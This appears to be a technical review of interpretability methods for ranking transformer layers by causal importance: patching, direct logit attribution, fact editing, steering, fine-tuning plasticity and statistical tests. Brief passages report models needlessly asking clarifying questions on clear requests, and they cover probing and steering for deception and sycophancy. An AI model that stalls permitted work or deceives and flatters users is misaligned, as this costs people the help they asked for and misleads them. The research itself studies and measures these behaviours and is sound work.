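In an early test, Syed and colleagues estimated the effects of edges, the connections between pairs of components, in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice the size of the true effects. They were still good enough for shortlisting edges: choosing edges by these estimates recovered circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, and did so better overall than a slower search using real patches.

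Kramár and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to find the most important components, including the passes spent checking candidates. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than every other shortcut they tried, such as patching random groups of components together, and their two corrections to it reduced the number of important components it missed. But they tested neurons and parts of attention heads, not whole layers. Patching a whole layer makes a larger change, so a linear approximation may be less accurate.

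In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested the outputs of whole layers on 100 pairs of sentences in which the model must supply the correct one of two names. Their method, relevance patching, replaces the gradient in the attribution patching formula with coefficients from relevance propagation. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and true effects, first with gradients and then with relevance coefficients.

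| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

In GPT-2 large, gradient estimates for the MLPs were useless, and relevance patching corrected them almost completely. The estimates improved much less in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. All these results come from one simple task, so they don't establish how well relevance patching works on other tasks.

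Zhang and Wang asked where the error comes from. One might expect it to depend on how sharply the patched component's own activation function bends. But when they corrected for this local curvature, the error exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. They therefore add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

corrected estimate = δ · ∇M + ½ δᵀHδ

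Here δ is the difference between the two activations, and H contains the second derivatives of the metric, which describe how the gradient changes. When δ is large, the method splits it into several steps and applies the formula to each. The table gives the paper's error measure, which is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects and expressed as a percentage.

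| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works very well for names in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and doubles the error. For factual recall, even five steps leave most of the error. The correction relies on the metric changing smoothly, so it also can't fix the estimate in the saturation example, where the slope and the second derivative are both zero at a = 2.

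With five steps, the accuracy was similar to that of integrated gradients in most comparisons. However, correcting the estimate for one head takes at least one separate backward pass, while patching that head gives the exact effect in a single forward pass. For heads and whole layers, there seems to be little reason to correct an estimate instead of running the patch.

In a more practical follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observed that the errors for many components on a given prompt have the same sign. Exactly patching a small, representative sample therefore shows how far to shift the remaining estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time checking only the largest estimates. They also used each attention head's typical error on earlier prompts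 to correct the estimate of its average effect. This cut the error by 75% to 79% for factual prompts in two Qwen models, but increased it by 52% for names in one of them.

### Two robot models

Gradient estimates can be much more accurate for one model than for another, even in the same experiment. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions, for example by using synonyms, naming an absent object or changing "left" to "right", and compared estimated with measured effects for selected layers in the part of each model that generates the movements.

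In GR00T N1.7, the estimated effects and those measured by patching had a correlation of 0.946, so the estimates could almost have replaced patching. In π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For reversed direction words, the π0.5 estimates were more strongly positive than for any other change, while patching gave negative effects. Excluding these reversals raised the correlation only to 0.097, so the sign errors don't explain the whole failure.

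The two models differ in several ways, and the experiment can't show which difference matters. Still, anyone planning to rank layers by gradients can first patch a sample of them and check that the gradient estimates agree with the patching results.

### Direct logit attribution

Another shortcut needs no gradient and no second input. Because the residual stream is a sum, each layer's output contributes separately to the logits. If w_A and w_B are the lists of weights that the network's last matrix uses for answers A and B, then

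direct contribution of a layer = layer's output · (w_A − w_B)

Direct logit attribution measures how much each layer contributes directly to the margin. Researchers usually hold the final normalisation at its ordinary value, so that the contributions of the layers and the input embedding add up to the margin, apart from any constant the network adds. A layer's contribution equals the direct part of the fall in the margin when that layer is skipped.

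Direct logit attribution therefore leaves out everything a layer does by changing what later layers compute. A head that moves a name to the position where a later layer uses it may be essential and still get a score near zero. This omission matters most for early layers, since most of their effect is indirect. The method can also overrate a layer whose contribution a later layer would replace. Both errors occur in the three-block example. The first two columns of numbers are for s = +1, and the last two are for patching from s = +1 into s = −1.

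| Block | Direct contribution to D | Fall in D when skipped | Gradient estimate | Change in D when patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Direct logit attribution assigns the whole margin to block 2 and none to block 1, because only block 2 adds anything to d. Skipping the blocks instead ranks block 1 above block 2. Direct contributions are good for finding the layers that write the answer into the residual stream, but poor for finding the layers it depends on.

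### Routing weights

In some recent architectures, a layer's input is a weighted mixture of earlier states, with weights that the network computes as it runs. Reading these routing weights takes no extra computation. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested whether a large weight indicates an important source, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 200 questions that ask for the value paired with a given key. He removed one source at a time from the mixture, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell.

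A source's average weight did not predict the effect of removing it. In the mixtures that feed the MLPs, the current state had 60% of the weight and the input embedding had 23%. But removing the embedding lowered the log-probability by 6.38, while removing the current state lowered it by 1.25. The most recently completed group of layers had about 9% of the weight, and removing it made almost no difference.

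Javadov also loaded an ordinary model, trained without routing, into the same architecture. A fixed formula set its routing weights, placing 84% on the current state for every input. Those weights were just as easy to read, but they contained no information about what the model had learned. The evidence comes from one small model that answered only 54% of the four-choice questions correctly, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere.

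## Whether the layers a decision depends on are the places to change it

People often look for the layer behind a decision because they want to change the decision, and they tend to reason that if the decision is made at layer L, they should change it at L. This assumes that a method for finding where a decision comes from also measures how the network would respond to a change there, and that the same change would work less well at other layers. Both assumptions are easy to test by making the change at many layers and comparing the results.

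### Changing the decision in the three-block example

With s = +1, the margin D is 2 and the network picks A. Suppose someone wants to move D to −2 by adding a number to one coordinate of the stream after one of the blocks. If they change d after block 2, block 3 cancels three quarters of the change, so they need to add −16. After block 3, nothing cancels the change, so −4 is enough.

| Where the number is added | Fall in D when that block is skipped | Number needed in d | Number needed in u |
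|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 2 | −16 | −2 |
| After block 2 | 0.5 | −16 | −2.67 |
| After block 3 | 0 | −4 | None works |

The best place to steer through d is therefore just after block 3, which contributes nothing to the decision. The best place to steer through u is after block 1. Steering through u after block 3 is too late because nothing after that point uses u. So the best layer depends on the steering direction as well as on the network.

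Changing weights gives a similar result. Suppose again that block 3 has separate weights for u and d, 1.5 and −0.75. Block 3 had no part in the original answer, but changing its weight for d to −2.75 makes it add 1.5 − 5.5 = −4, and D becomes −2. Getting the same result from block 2 would take a much larger change, from 2 to −14 in its coefficient.

### Editing facts

Model editing changes a network's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to apply their editing method, ROME. ROME changes one weight matrix in one MLP so that the MLP produces a chosen output for the edited subject, while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default because tracing effects averaged over many facts were largest in the early layers.

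An average can hide a lot, though. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing predicts the success of edits to individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, and edited each one separately at nine different layers. Their measure of success was

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability all the way to 100%. For the tracing effect at a layer, they used the recovery from restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers, at whichever token position gave the most.

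If the argument were right, edits at layer 6 would work best on the facts with large tracing effects there. The correlation was −0.13, so they worked very slightly worse. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see what explained the variation in edit success:

| Used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
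| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once you know which layer was edited, the tracing result adds 0.1 percentage points.

There was little variation in success left to predict, however. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects how badly edits work at the last layer. But if an edit works at nearly every layer, there is little need to find the fact first. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range where ROME and similar methods usually work, and the edits still succeeded.

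Hase and colleagues' finding held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and a localisation method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. It also held when they scored edits by whether the new answer appeared for paraphrased prompts, and by whether answers about similar subjects stayed the same.

### Edits that resemble tracing more closely

One could object that inserting a false fact is a different problem from finding a true one, so Hase and colleagues designed four more editing tasks that come progressively closer to what tracing does. Their example prompt is about where the Autonomous University of Madrid is located.

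| Task | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the answer from the noised run more likely |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noised | Make "Spain" more likely |

They tried each task with ROME, with a related method called MEMIT that spreads the change over several layers, and with ordinary fine-tuning of either one layer or five. Here the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left far more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Restoring exactly the same five layers that were edited made no real difference.

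The clearest link was in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points. That task copies the set-up of tracing, including the noise, and has little practical use. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. I find the result for erasure more striking than it may first look from the numbers, because knowing where a fact is stored ought to help with deleting it, and it didn't.

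Hase and colleagues reply that finding where the network carries information about the answer as it processes the prompt, as tracing does, is different from finding where a change would best alter the answer. Since every layer adds to the same stream, an edit at one layer may override what several others have added. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this would be surprising, because a transformer's layers can't be reordered freely without great damage. It is perhaps less surprising given that Lad and colleagues could swap neighbouring layers and keep most of a model's accuracy.

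Tracing did help with choosing which token to target. It highlighted the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. These experiments cover two fairly small models and short English prompts about simple facts, so the results could differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

### Steering a wrong sign

Steering changes activations but not weights, so it might depend more closely on where a decision is made. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) tested this on one kind of mistake, in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in a long calculation but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. For instance, Qwen-2.5-72B gave 323 for a determinant that equals 83 because it wrote a minus instead of a plus. The study covers 3,253 correct and incorrect solutions from five models on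 two tasks, determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts.

The researchers located the decision with the logit lens, which applies the network's final matrix to the stream after each layer, as though the network ended there. They found the layer where the sign the model wrote led the other sign by the most, and called the decision late if that layer was in the last quarter of the network. They steered the model at the late layers that contributed most directly to the sign, by subtracting a direction that promotes minus signs. The table gives percentages, with steering results for the highest of three strengths.

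| Model | Errors decided late, determinants | Errors decided late, integration | Wrong minuses flipped, determinants | Wrong minuses flipped, integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72 | 70 | 39 | 54 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95 | 95 | 34 | 76 |
| Phi-4 | 97 | 100 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94 | 97 | 35 | 81 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80 | 100 | 28 | 37 |

Success on the held-out test cases ranged from 4% to 93%. A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 signs, so the effect was specific to the chosen direction. Phi-4 had the most consistently late decisions and was by far the hardest to steer, as the researchers had predicted before they scored the held-out cases.

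A late peak is weak evidence about location, though. On 48 plain subtraction problems, which the models almost always got right, four of the five models peaked late every time, usually at the last layer. Correct signs in the main tasks also mostly peaked late. A measurement that gives nearly the same depth for everything could hardly have predicted which models would resist steering. The table shows that we can learn little about steering from this kind of reading, but it doesn't show whether an intervention would have located the decision better.

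### What the ablations add

Agarwal and colleagues also removed the sign direction from the outputs of the suspected layers. In models other than Llama, removing it from any single layer lowered the wrong sign's lead by at most 0.63 logits on the held-back cases. Removing it from five layers together had a much larger effect in some models. For Llama on integration, the lead fell from 14.61 to 7.52, whereas removing it from random sets of five layers lowered the lead by 0.29 on average. For Qwen on determinants, removing it from five suspected layers lowered the lead by 2.52. Evidently, several layers write the same sign, and removing the direction from one leaves enough others to keep the wrong sign ahead.

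In Phi-4, about 15 late layers write the sign, and its median lead on determinants is 17.8 logits. Replacing the outputs of the 15 layers with the largest direct contributions by their averages lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits. A combined intervention that also switched off some attention lowered it by about 7 logits on both tasks but flipped no signs. Steering flipped only about half of the signs, even when its strength was adjusted to each case.

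Removing the direction from Phi-4's five chosen layers lowered the lead on determinants by 0.19, but removing it from five random layers lowered it by 2.70 on average. By this test, the layers that the readouts picked out were worse than a random choice. It is therefore doubtful that localisation succeeded in Phi-4 and only the steering failed.

Mistral is a better example of how steering can have a large effect even when ablation has a modest one. Removing the direction from its five layers lowered the lead by only about 0.3 logits on each task, although the fall was larger (2.73 and 1.41) in cases where the wrong sign started with a lead of at least 2. Steering flipped 34% and 76% of the wrong minuses.

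Agarwal and colleagues suggest that steering depends on how layers write the sign. Some layers push towards a minus whatever the model is writing, while others strengthen whichever sign is already ahead, and they expect subtraction to work only on the first kind. But layer 79 of Llama is clearly the second kind, and Llama on integration had the highest success rate in the table. Five models are too few to treat this as a rule.

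The subtraction that flips wrong signs also flips correct minuses. In Llama, it flipped 95% of the correct minuses in determinants and none of the 72 correct pluses. The direction represents a minus sign rather than a mistake, so subtracting it in every calculation would ruin many right answers.

### Layers for detecting and layers for steering

Choosing a steering layer by how well a probe works there also has problems. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares the best layers for probing and steering in Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model.

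| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Best five layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

For two of the three behaviours, the steering layers end nine or ten layers before the best detection layer. The match for deception is weaker evidence than it appears, because probes were almost perfect at every layer from 11 to 20. The gap for the other two may exist because a change in an early layer can affect the computation in many later layers, while a probe at a later layer benefits from what those layers have already computed.

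The researchers judged which layers were "best for steering" by how far steering moved the model's yes-or-no answer when asked whether a transcript showed the behaviour. This measure doesn't always match how steering changes what the model does. On unfamiliar high-stakes conversations, the strongest steering moved those answers by 1.34 times the normal gap between the two classes, but another model's ratings of the replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. For sycophancy about maths, one setting moved the answers in the wrong direction while the rated sycophancy of the replies rose from about 1 to 9.42. A search based on behaviour might therefore have chosen different layers.

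Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, tested several ways of choosing a layer to steer without trying the steering first, using five models and six tasks that steer a model towards a personality trait. When they steered at one layer, choosing the layer where the two classes of activations were easiest to separate did worse than choosing at random in three of the five models. In Qwen2.5-3B, it lowered the probability of the desired answer from 64.3% without steering to 61.1%.

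Their alternative scores a layer by the differences between paired examples, which the usual steering vector averages. The score is the total length of the shortest tree of straight lines joining these differences, so it is higher where they are more spread out. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the class averages stay fixed and the examples become more varied, this score goes up while separability goes down. The two methods can therefore rank layers in opposite orders. The new score beat random choice in all five models, but by less than 0.3 percentage points in the two largest. It's not obvious why more spread-out differences should have a more useful average.

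### Trying a small change first

It may be simpler to try a weak version of the intervention. In the three-block example, adding −0.1 to d after block 2 lowers D by 0.025, and adding it after block 3 lowers D by 0.1. Because the network is linear, scaling these results up gives exactly the changes needed to reverse the decision, −16 after block 2 and −4 after block 3. Real networks aren't linear, so whether this works for them has to be tested.

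In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested it on 3,000 questions from nine datasets. They built steering directions at two layers of Qwen3-1.7B, applied them at a strength of 0.1, and used the response to forecast both the intended effect and the damage to other answers at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5. The table gives the forecasts' AUROC (0.5 is chance) on a subset of 500 questions.

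| Information used for the forecast | Intended effect | Damage to related questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original answers, the layer and the method | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| The same, plus static measures of localisation | 0.678 | 0.568 |
| All of these, plus the response to the weak trial | 0.798 | 0.840 |

The static measures, such as how well the activations separate the right answer from a wrong one, added almost nothing. It is not very surprising that a weak push predicts the effect of a stronger one at the same place, but the trial takes little computation and also warns of side effects. In a small test on 100 questions, Jing and colleagues used the forecasts to choose a strength or to leave the model unchanged. When the aim was to suppress an answer, this method reduced the rate of damage to related questions from 6.0% with a fixed strength to 1.8%. It needed fewer than three trials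 per choice on average, compared with 26 for a full search.

The steering was weak. The best directions had the intended effect in 13.1% of cases, against 9.5% for random ones, and they didn't reliably correct wrong answers when the model generated text. The steering trial also did not predict the results of ROME edits well, so a layer that responds well to steering may still be the wrong place to change the weights permanently.

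### Necessity and plasticity

Fine-tuning differs from editing and steering because the training procedure decides how much to change each layer. A layer's plasticity is the size of that change. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, measured it as

P = ‖ΔW‖

where ΔW is the change in the layer's weights, so P is the distance they moved. They mostly fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction for each chosen matrix. They also measured each layer's necessity, the rise in loss when it is skipped. The rank correlation between the two, averaged over tasks, is the model's necessity–plasticity alignment. It is positive if the layers a model needs most are also the ones that fine-tuning changes most.

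In all eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, the alignment was negative. Early layers were the most necessary, but training changed late layers the most. Fine-tuning only the most necessary layers would therefore leave out the layers that training changes most.

Mamba models gave the opposite result. These state-space models carry information along a text in a running state instead of using attention. The alignment was positive in all four that Abbes and colleagues tested, from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and strongly positive, at 0.54, in RWKV6-3B, another model without standard attention. Falcon-Mamba-7B, which also lacks standard attention, was an exception at −0.02. The largest transformers, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, were both near zero instead of negative. Their early layers were still the most necessary, but fine-tuning changed some early layers a lot as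 well.

The first layer explains part of the pattern but not all of it. Skipping that layer ruins almost anything a transformer does, so it could have produced the negative correlations on its own. When Abbes and colleagues left it out of the rankings, the correlations moved towards zero but stayed negative in every transformer up to 14 billion parameters. The Mamba results barely changed.

They also fine-tuned all the weights of 13 models to check whether LoRA was responsible, and the sign of the alignment stayed the same. The check matters because plasticity can depend on which weights are free to change. In the three-block example, the first training step to lower D changes the coefficients of blocks 1, 2 and 3 in the ratio 2 : 0.25 : 0, the same order as their necessity. But if block 3 has separate weights for u and d, the ratio becomes 2 : 0.25 : 2.24, which makes block 3 the most plastic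 even though it is still the least necessary.

Zamba2-2.7B, which mixes the two designs, gives further evidence. It has 45 Mamba blocks and 9 blocks with attention, and its overall alignment is close to zero (0.05). The attention blocks are 17% of the layers, but they received 36% of the total LoRA change and had only 10% of the total necessity. These results are from a single model, so they could reflect where its designers put the attention blocks.

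Abbes and colleagues explain the transformer pattern by where information enters and leaves the network. The input enters at the bottom, so all later layers depend on how the first ones process it, while a late layer can change the output directly without disturbing much else. In Mamba, they argue, every layer reads the current token through its own gate, so no layer has the first layer's special role. If they are right, the pattern should disappear in a transformer that feeds the input to every layer, but nobody has tested this yet.

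### Forgetting an earlier task

A layer that changes a lot in fine-tuning is not necessarily the best one to train. Abbes and colleagues tested one possible drawback of training only the most plastic layers, which is that the model may forget an earlier task. They fine-tuned either the most plastic or the least plastic layers of a model on one task, then fine-tuned the same layers on a second task. They measured forgetting by dividing the perplexity on the first task after the second round of training by the perplexity before it.

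Training the most plastic layers caused significantly more forgetting in transformers (p < 0.001), but the choice of layers made no detectable difference in Mamba-style models (p = 0.45). The researchers think successive tasks overwrite each other in the same few late layers of a transformer.

The least plastic layers might forget less simply because they had learned less. The averages suggest that this is part of the story:

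| Models | Layers trained | Perplexity on first task before second | Forgetting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Most plastic | 1.71 | 3.24 |
| Transformers | Least plastic | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Mamba-style | Most plastic | 6.53 | 2.11 |
| Mamba-style | Least plastic | 6.73 | 2.00 |

Abbes and colleagues argue that a 17% difference in starting perplexity can't explain a 39% difference in forgetting. That argument isn't strong, because the two needn't change in proportion. Multiplying the columns gives better evidence, with a rough final perplexity of 5.5 for the most plastic layers of transformers and 4.7 for the least plastic. The most plastic layers started with lower perplexity on the first task and ended with higher perplexity, so they do seem to forget more. The test used only two tasks at a time and one LoRA set-up, and longer sequences of tasks could give different results.

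### Training only the located layers

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), however, in *Human Interventions as Labels*, found one model in which locating a decision clearly helped to change it. They studied language models that ask unnecessary questions. For example, a user tells the model to ship the draft addressed to Sam, there is only one such draft, and the model asks which draft the user means. Four of the five models asked such questions on 84% to 90% of clear requests, and Phi-4 did so on 36%.

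To locate the decision, the researchers moved the activation at each of several layers along a probe's direction, from values typical of asking towards and past those typical of acting. At the best layer, this turned between 72% and 100% of the unnecessary questions into actions, depending on the model. The best layer was between 55% and 81% of the way through the network. These results are a stronger basis for choosing layers than tracing or a readout, because the researchers had already changed the decision at the layers they identified.

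They then trained each model on corrected examples with LoRA, applied once to the layers around the located one and once to all layers. A trained model passed if it needed far fewer corrections, still asked about requests that really were ambiguous, and did about as well as before on a general test. Most models had three complete runs.

| Model | Runs passed, located layers only | Runs passed, all layers |
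|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Training all the layers made Qwen drop too many of its legitimate questions, and training only the located layers avoided this. In Gemma, however, training only the located layers made the model stop asking questions altogether, even about ambiguous requests. Overall, training all the layers was safer.

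The comparison changes the number of trained layers as well as their position, and the number seems to matter a lot. Zavattari and colleagues varied it in gemma, which has 26 layers. With three layers, training couldn't fit the corrections. With 8 to 12, the model learned never to ask. It learned to act on clear requests and still ask about ambiguous ones only when 18 layers were trained. In Qwen, 8 of 36 layers were enough. A small group of layers may be able to learn a crude rule but not its exceptions.

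Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict which models suit restricted training. They first guessed that it works when the direction for asking is nearly perpendicular to one for the general style of asking, as it was in Qwen but not in gemma. In OLMo-3 the two directions were even closer to perpendicular than in Qwen, but restricted training failed. They then wrote down a second rule, based on how deep the located layers are. It predicted that Phi-4 would lose too many legitimate questions. In the first run Phi-4 lost nine, within the limit of ten, and failed instead because it hadn't reduced the overseer's workload enough. They didn't try to fit a third rule to the same five models.

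## How to test a ranking of layers

You can test a ranking of layers only if it predicts the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet. The prediction needs to name the intervention, the decision metric, the inputs and the comparison, as in "Skipping layers 14, 17 and 20 will lower the margin more than skipping three random layers, on prompts not used to choose them." "Layer 14 is important" is too vague to test. A ranking can predict the effects of one intervention correctly and fail for another. In the three-block example, ranking the blocks by necessity gives the order 1, 2, 3. That order correctly predicts the effects of patching each block's output, but it doesn't predict that adding a number to d works best after block 3.

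### A procedure

1. Divide the inputs into two sets and rank the layers using only the first.
2. Choose how many layers to intervene on, and write down what should happen.
3. On the second set of inputs, intervene on the top-ranked layers, the bottom-ranked layers and many random sets of the same size.
4. Compare the top layers with random sets that disturb the network about as much.
5. Repeat the interventions on an unrelated task.

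A ranking needs to be tested on new inputs because some layer always ranks first, and the highest of 32 noisy scores is usually partly luck. The new inputs should also differ in wording and content. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, wrote down hypotheses about how GPT-2 small supplies the right one of two names, then tested the results on altered prompts. Restoring one attention head in layer 9 recovered 102% of the margin on the original prompts and 96% on reworded ones. Munigety also found features that responded to particular names and still did so on the altered prompts, but removing them there had much less effect. A test on new inputs must therefore check that the intervention still works, as well as that the component still responds.

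Comparing the top layers with the bottom ones is an easy test, since a ranking can pass it just by putting a few useless layers last. Random sets are a harder comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula for comparing a trained network with randomised ones, which works equally well for random sets of layers:

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as much damage) / (1 + number of random sets)

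With five random sets of layers, the p-value can't fall below 1/6, however good the ranking is. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 sets. In a small network you can test every possible set, since 12 layers give only 220 sets of three. But 55 of those sets include the first layer. If skipping that layer alone ruins the model, a quarter of the random sets will do about as much damage as the best-chosen set, so it makes sense to leave the first layer out of every set and report its effect separately.

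The top-ranked layers may also just be the ones that add most to the residual stream. To check this, researchers can measure how much each intervention changes the stream immediately after the layer, then compare sets of layers with similar totals. They can also remove only part of a large contribution. In the three-block example, block 1 adds 1 and block 2 adds 2, so removing half of block 2's contribution disturbs the stream as much as removing all of block 1's. D falls by 0.25 in the first case and by 2 in the second, so block 1's lead doesn't come from a larger disturbance. Sets shouldn't be matched by how much they change the final output, because that would remove the difference the test is meant to detect.

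### An invented example

Suppose someone ranks the layers of a 12-layer model by how much the model needs them to recall facts about landmarks. The unrelated task is choosing between "is" and "are". The full model's average margin is 4.0 on both tasks. The first layer is left out, and all the numbers in this table are invented.

| Layers skipped | Fall in margin, facts used for ranking | Fall in margin, new facts | Fall in margin, grammar |
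|---|---|---|---|
| Top three (2, 3 and 5) | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Bottom three (8, 9 and 11) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average of all other sets of three | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average of 20 sets with a similar disturbance | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The ranking passes the held-out test. Skipping the top three layers does far more damage than skipping the bottom three, and the effect shrinks only slightly on new facts. Suppose 3 of the other 164 sets do at least as much damage on new facts as the top three, and none of the 20 matched sets does. Then p is 4/165, or about 0.02, for the comparison with all other sets and 1/21, or about 0.05, for the comparison with the matched sets.

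But the ranking fails the specificity test, because skipping the same layers damages grammar just as much. The model does need layers 2, 3 and 5, but the experiment doesn't show that they matter more for facts than for grammar. A better ranking for finding fact-specific layers would score each layer by its effect on facts minus its effect on grammar, and would need its own test.

### Top-ranked against random attention heads

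Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, used much of this design on attention heads. They trained a probe on each head's output to distinguish, for example, honest answers from dishonest ones. They ranked the heads by probe accuracy, then almost completely suppressed either the top 15% or an equal number of random heads. The table gives the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's resulting answers that another language model judged to have each quality. The figures for random heads are the mean and standard deviation over five draws.

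| Quality | Unaltered model | Random heads suppressed | Top heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 61 | 40 ± 8 | 14 |
| Helpfulness | 85 | 77 ± 11 | 34 |
| Coherence | 79 | 69 ± 11 | 22 |
| Harmlessness | 44 | 35 ± 10 | 20 |
| Complexity | 71 | 67 ± 7 | 71 |
| Verbosity | 90 | 92 ± 2 | 96 |

In all six models tested, suppressing the top heads reduced honesty, helpfulness and coherence significantly more than suppressing random heads. The same was true for harmlessness in four models, verbosity in two and complexity in one. Honesty fell by 47 points when the top heads were suppressed, but it also fell by 21 when random heads were suppressed, so without the random control the whole drop would appear to be due to the choice of heads.

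Ma and colleagues test whether the top set does more damage than the average random set, which is easier than doing more damage than nearly all random sets. In Qwen3-4B, suppressing the top heads reduced harmlessness to 26%, while suppressing random heads reduced it to 39% on average. The test gives p = 0.047, but the gap is slightly less than one standard deviation, so perhaps one random set in six would do as much damage as the top set. The honesty result in the table is much stronger, at about three standard deviations.

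For five of the six qualities, the researchers tested the heads on the same data they had used to rank them. Only harmlessness had separate test questions, and its results were weaker than those for honesty, helpfulness and coherence. That could be a sign of overfitting, but some models also scored so low on harmlessness before any intervention that their scores had little room to fall. Yi-1.5-6B, for example, started at only 16% on one of the two harmlessness tests.

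A more serious problem is that the suppression may not have been switched on during the main specificity check. Ma and colleagues measured perplexity on ordinary text in four models, and in each model it was identical to two decimal places in every condition. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 10.14 with no heads suppressed, with the top heads suppressed and with random heads suppressed. Suppressing random heads had cut this model's honest answers by a third, so it could hardly have left perplexity unchanged.

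General damage could therefore explain some of the results, especially since the judge saw only the answer and could have marked garbled text as dishonest or unhelpful. Another experiment provides better evidence for specificity, because suppressing one quality's heads usually hurt that quality more than suppressing another quality's heads did. But the heads for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped substantially, and suppressing any one group affected the other two qualities.

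### Top-ranked against bottom-ranked layers

Abbes and colleagues tested rankings of whole layers by fine-tuning either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked layers, usually about a sixth of the total, and comparing the results. This tests whether a ranking predicts where training will help. A ranking of layers by how much the original model needs them could fail this test and still be correct.

The table gives the accuracy after training the top layers minus the accuracy after training the bottom ones, in percentage points, averaged over multiple-choice tasks. Resnorm is a published layer score that requires no training.

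| Ranking by | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mamba-790m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | −6.9 | +3.8 | −5.5 |
| Plasticity | −2.2 | −7.8 | −1.5 |
| Resnorm | +5.2 | +1.1 | +0.6 |

Training the most necessary layers worked better in Llama but worse in Qwen and Mamba. The smaller gaps may be noise. In Qwen3-14B, the top layers of a random ranking beat its bottom layers by 2.1 points, a larger gap than the 0.6 points for the plasticity ranking.

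Resnorm did no better than a random ranking when the researchers used a shared measure based mainly on perplexity and counted the tasks on which the top layers won, although it looks best in this table. Of seven tasks, it won three in Qwen3-8B and four in Llama-3.1-8B, while the random ranking won four in each. Gradients had the most wins of any method, with five in Qwen3-8B. If coin flips decided each task, a method would win at least five 23% of the time, so seven tasks are too few to distinguish these methods by counting wins.

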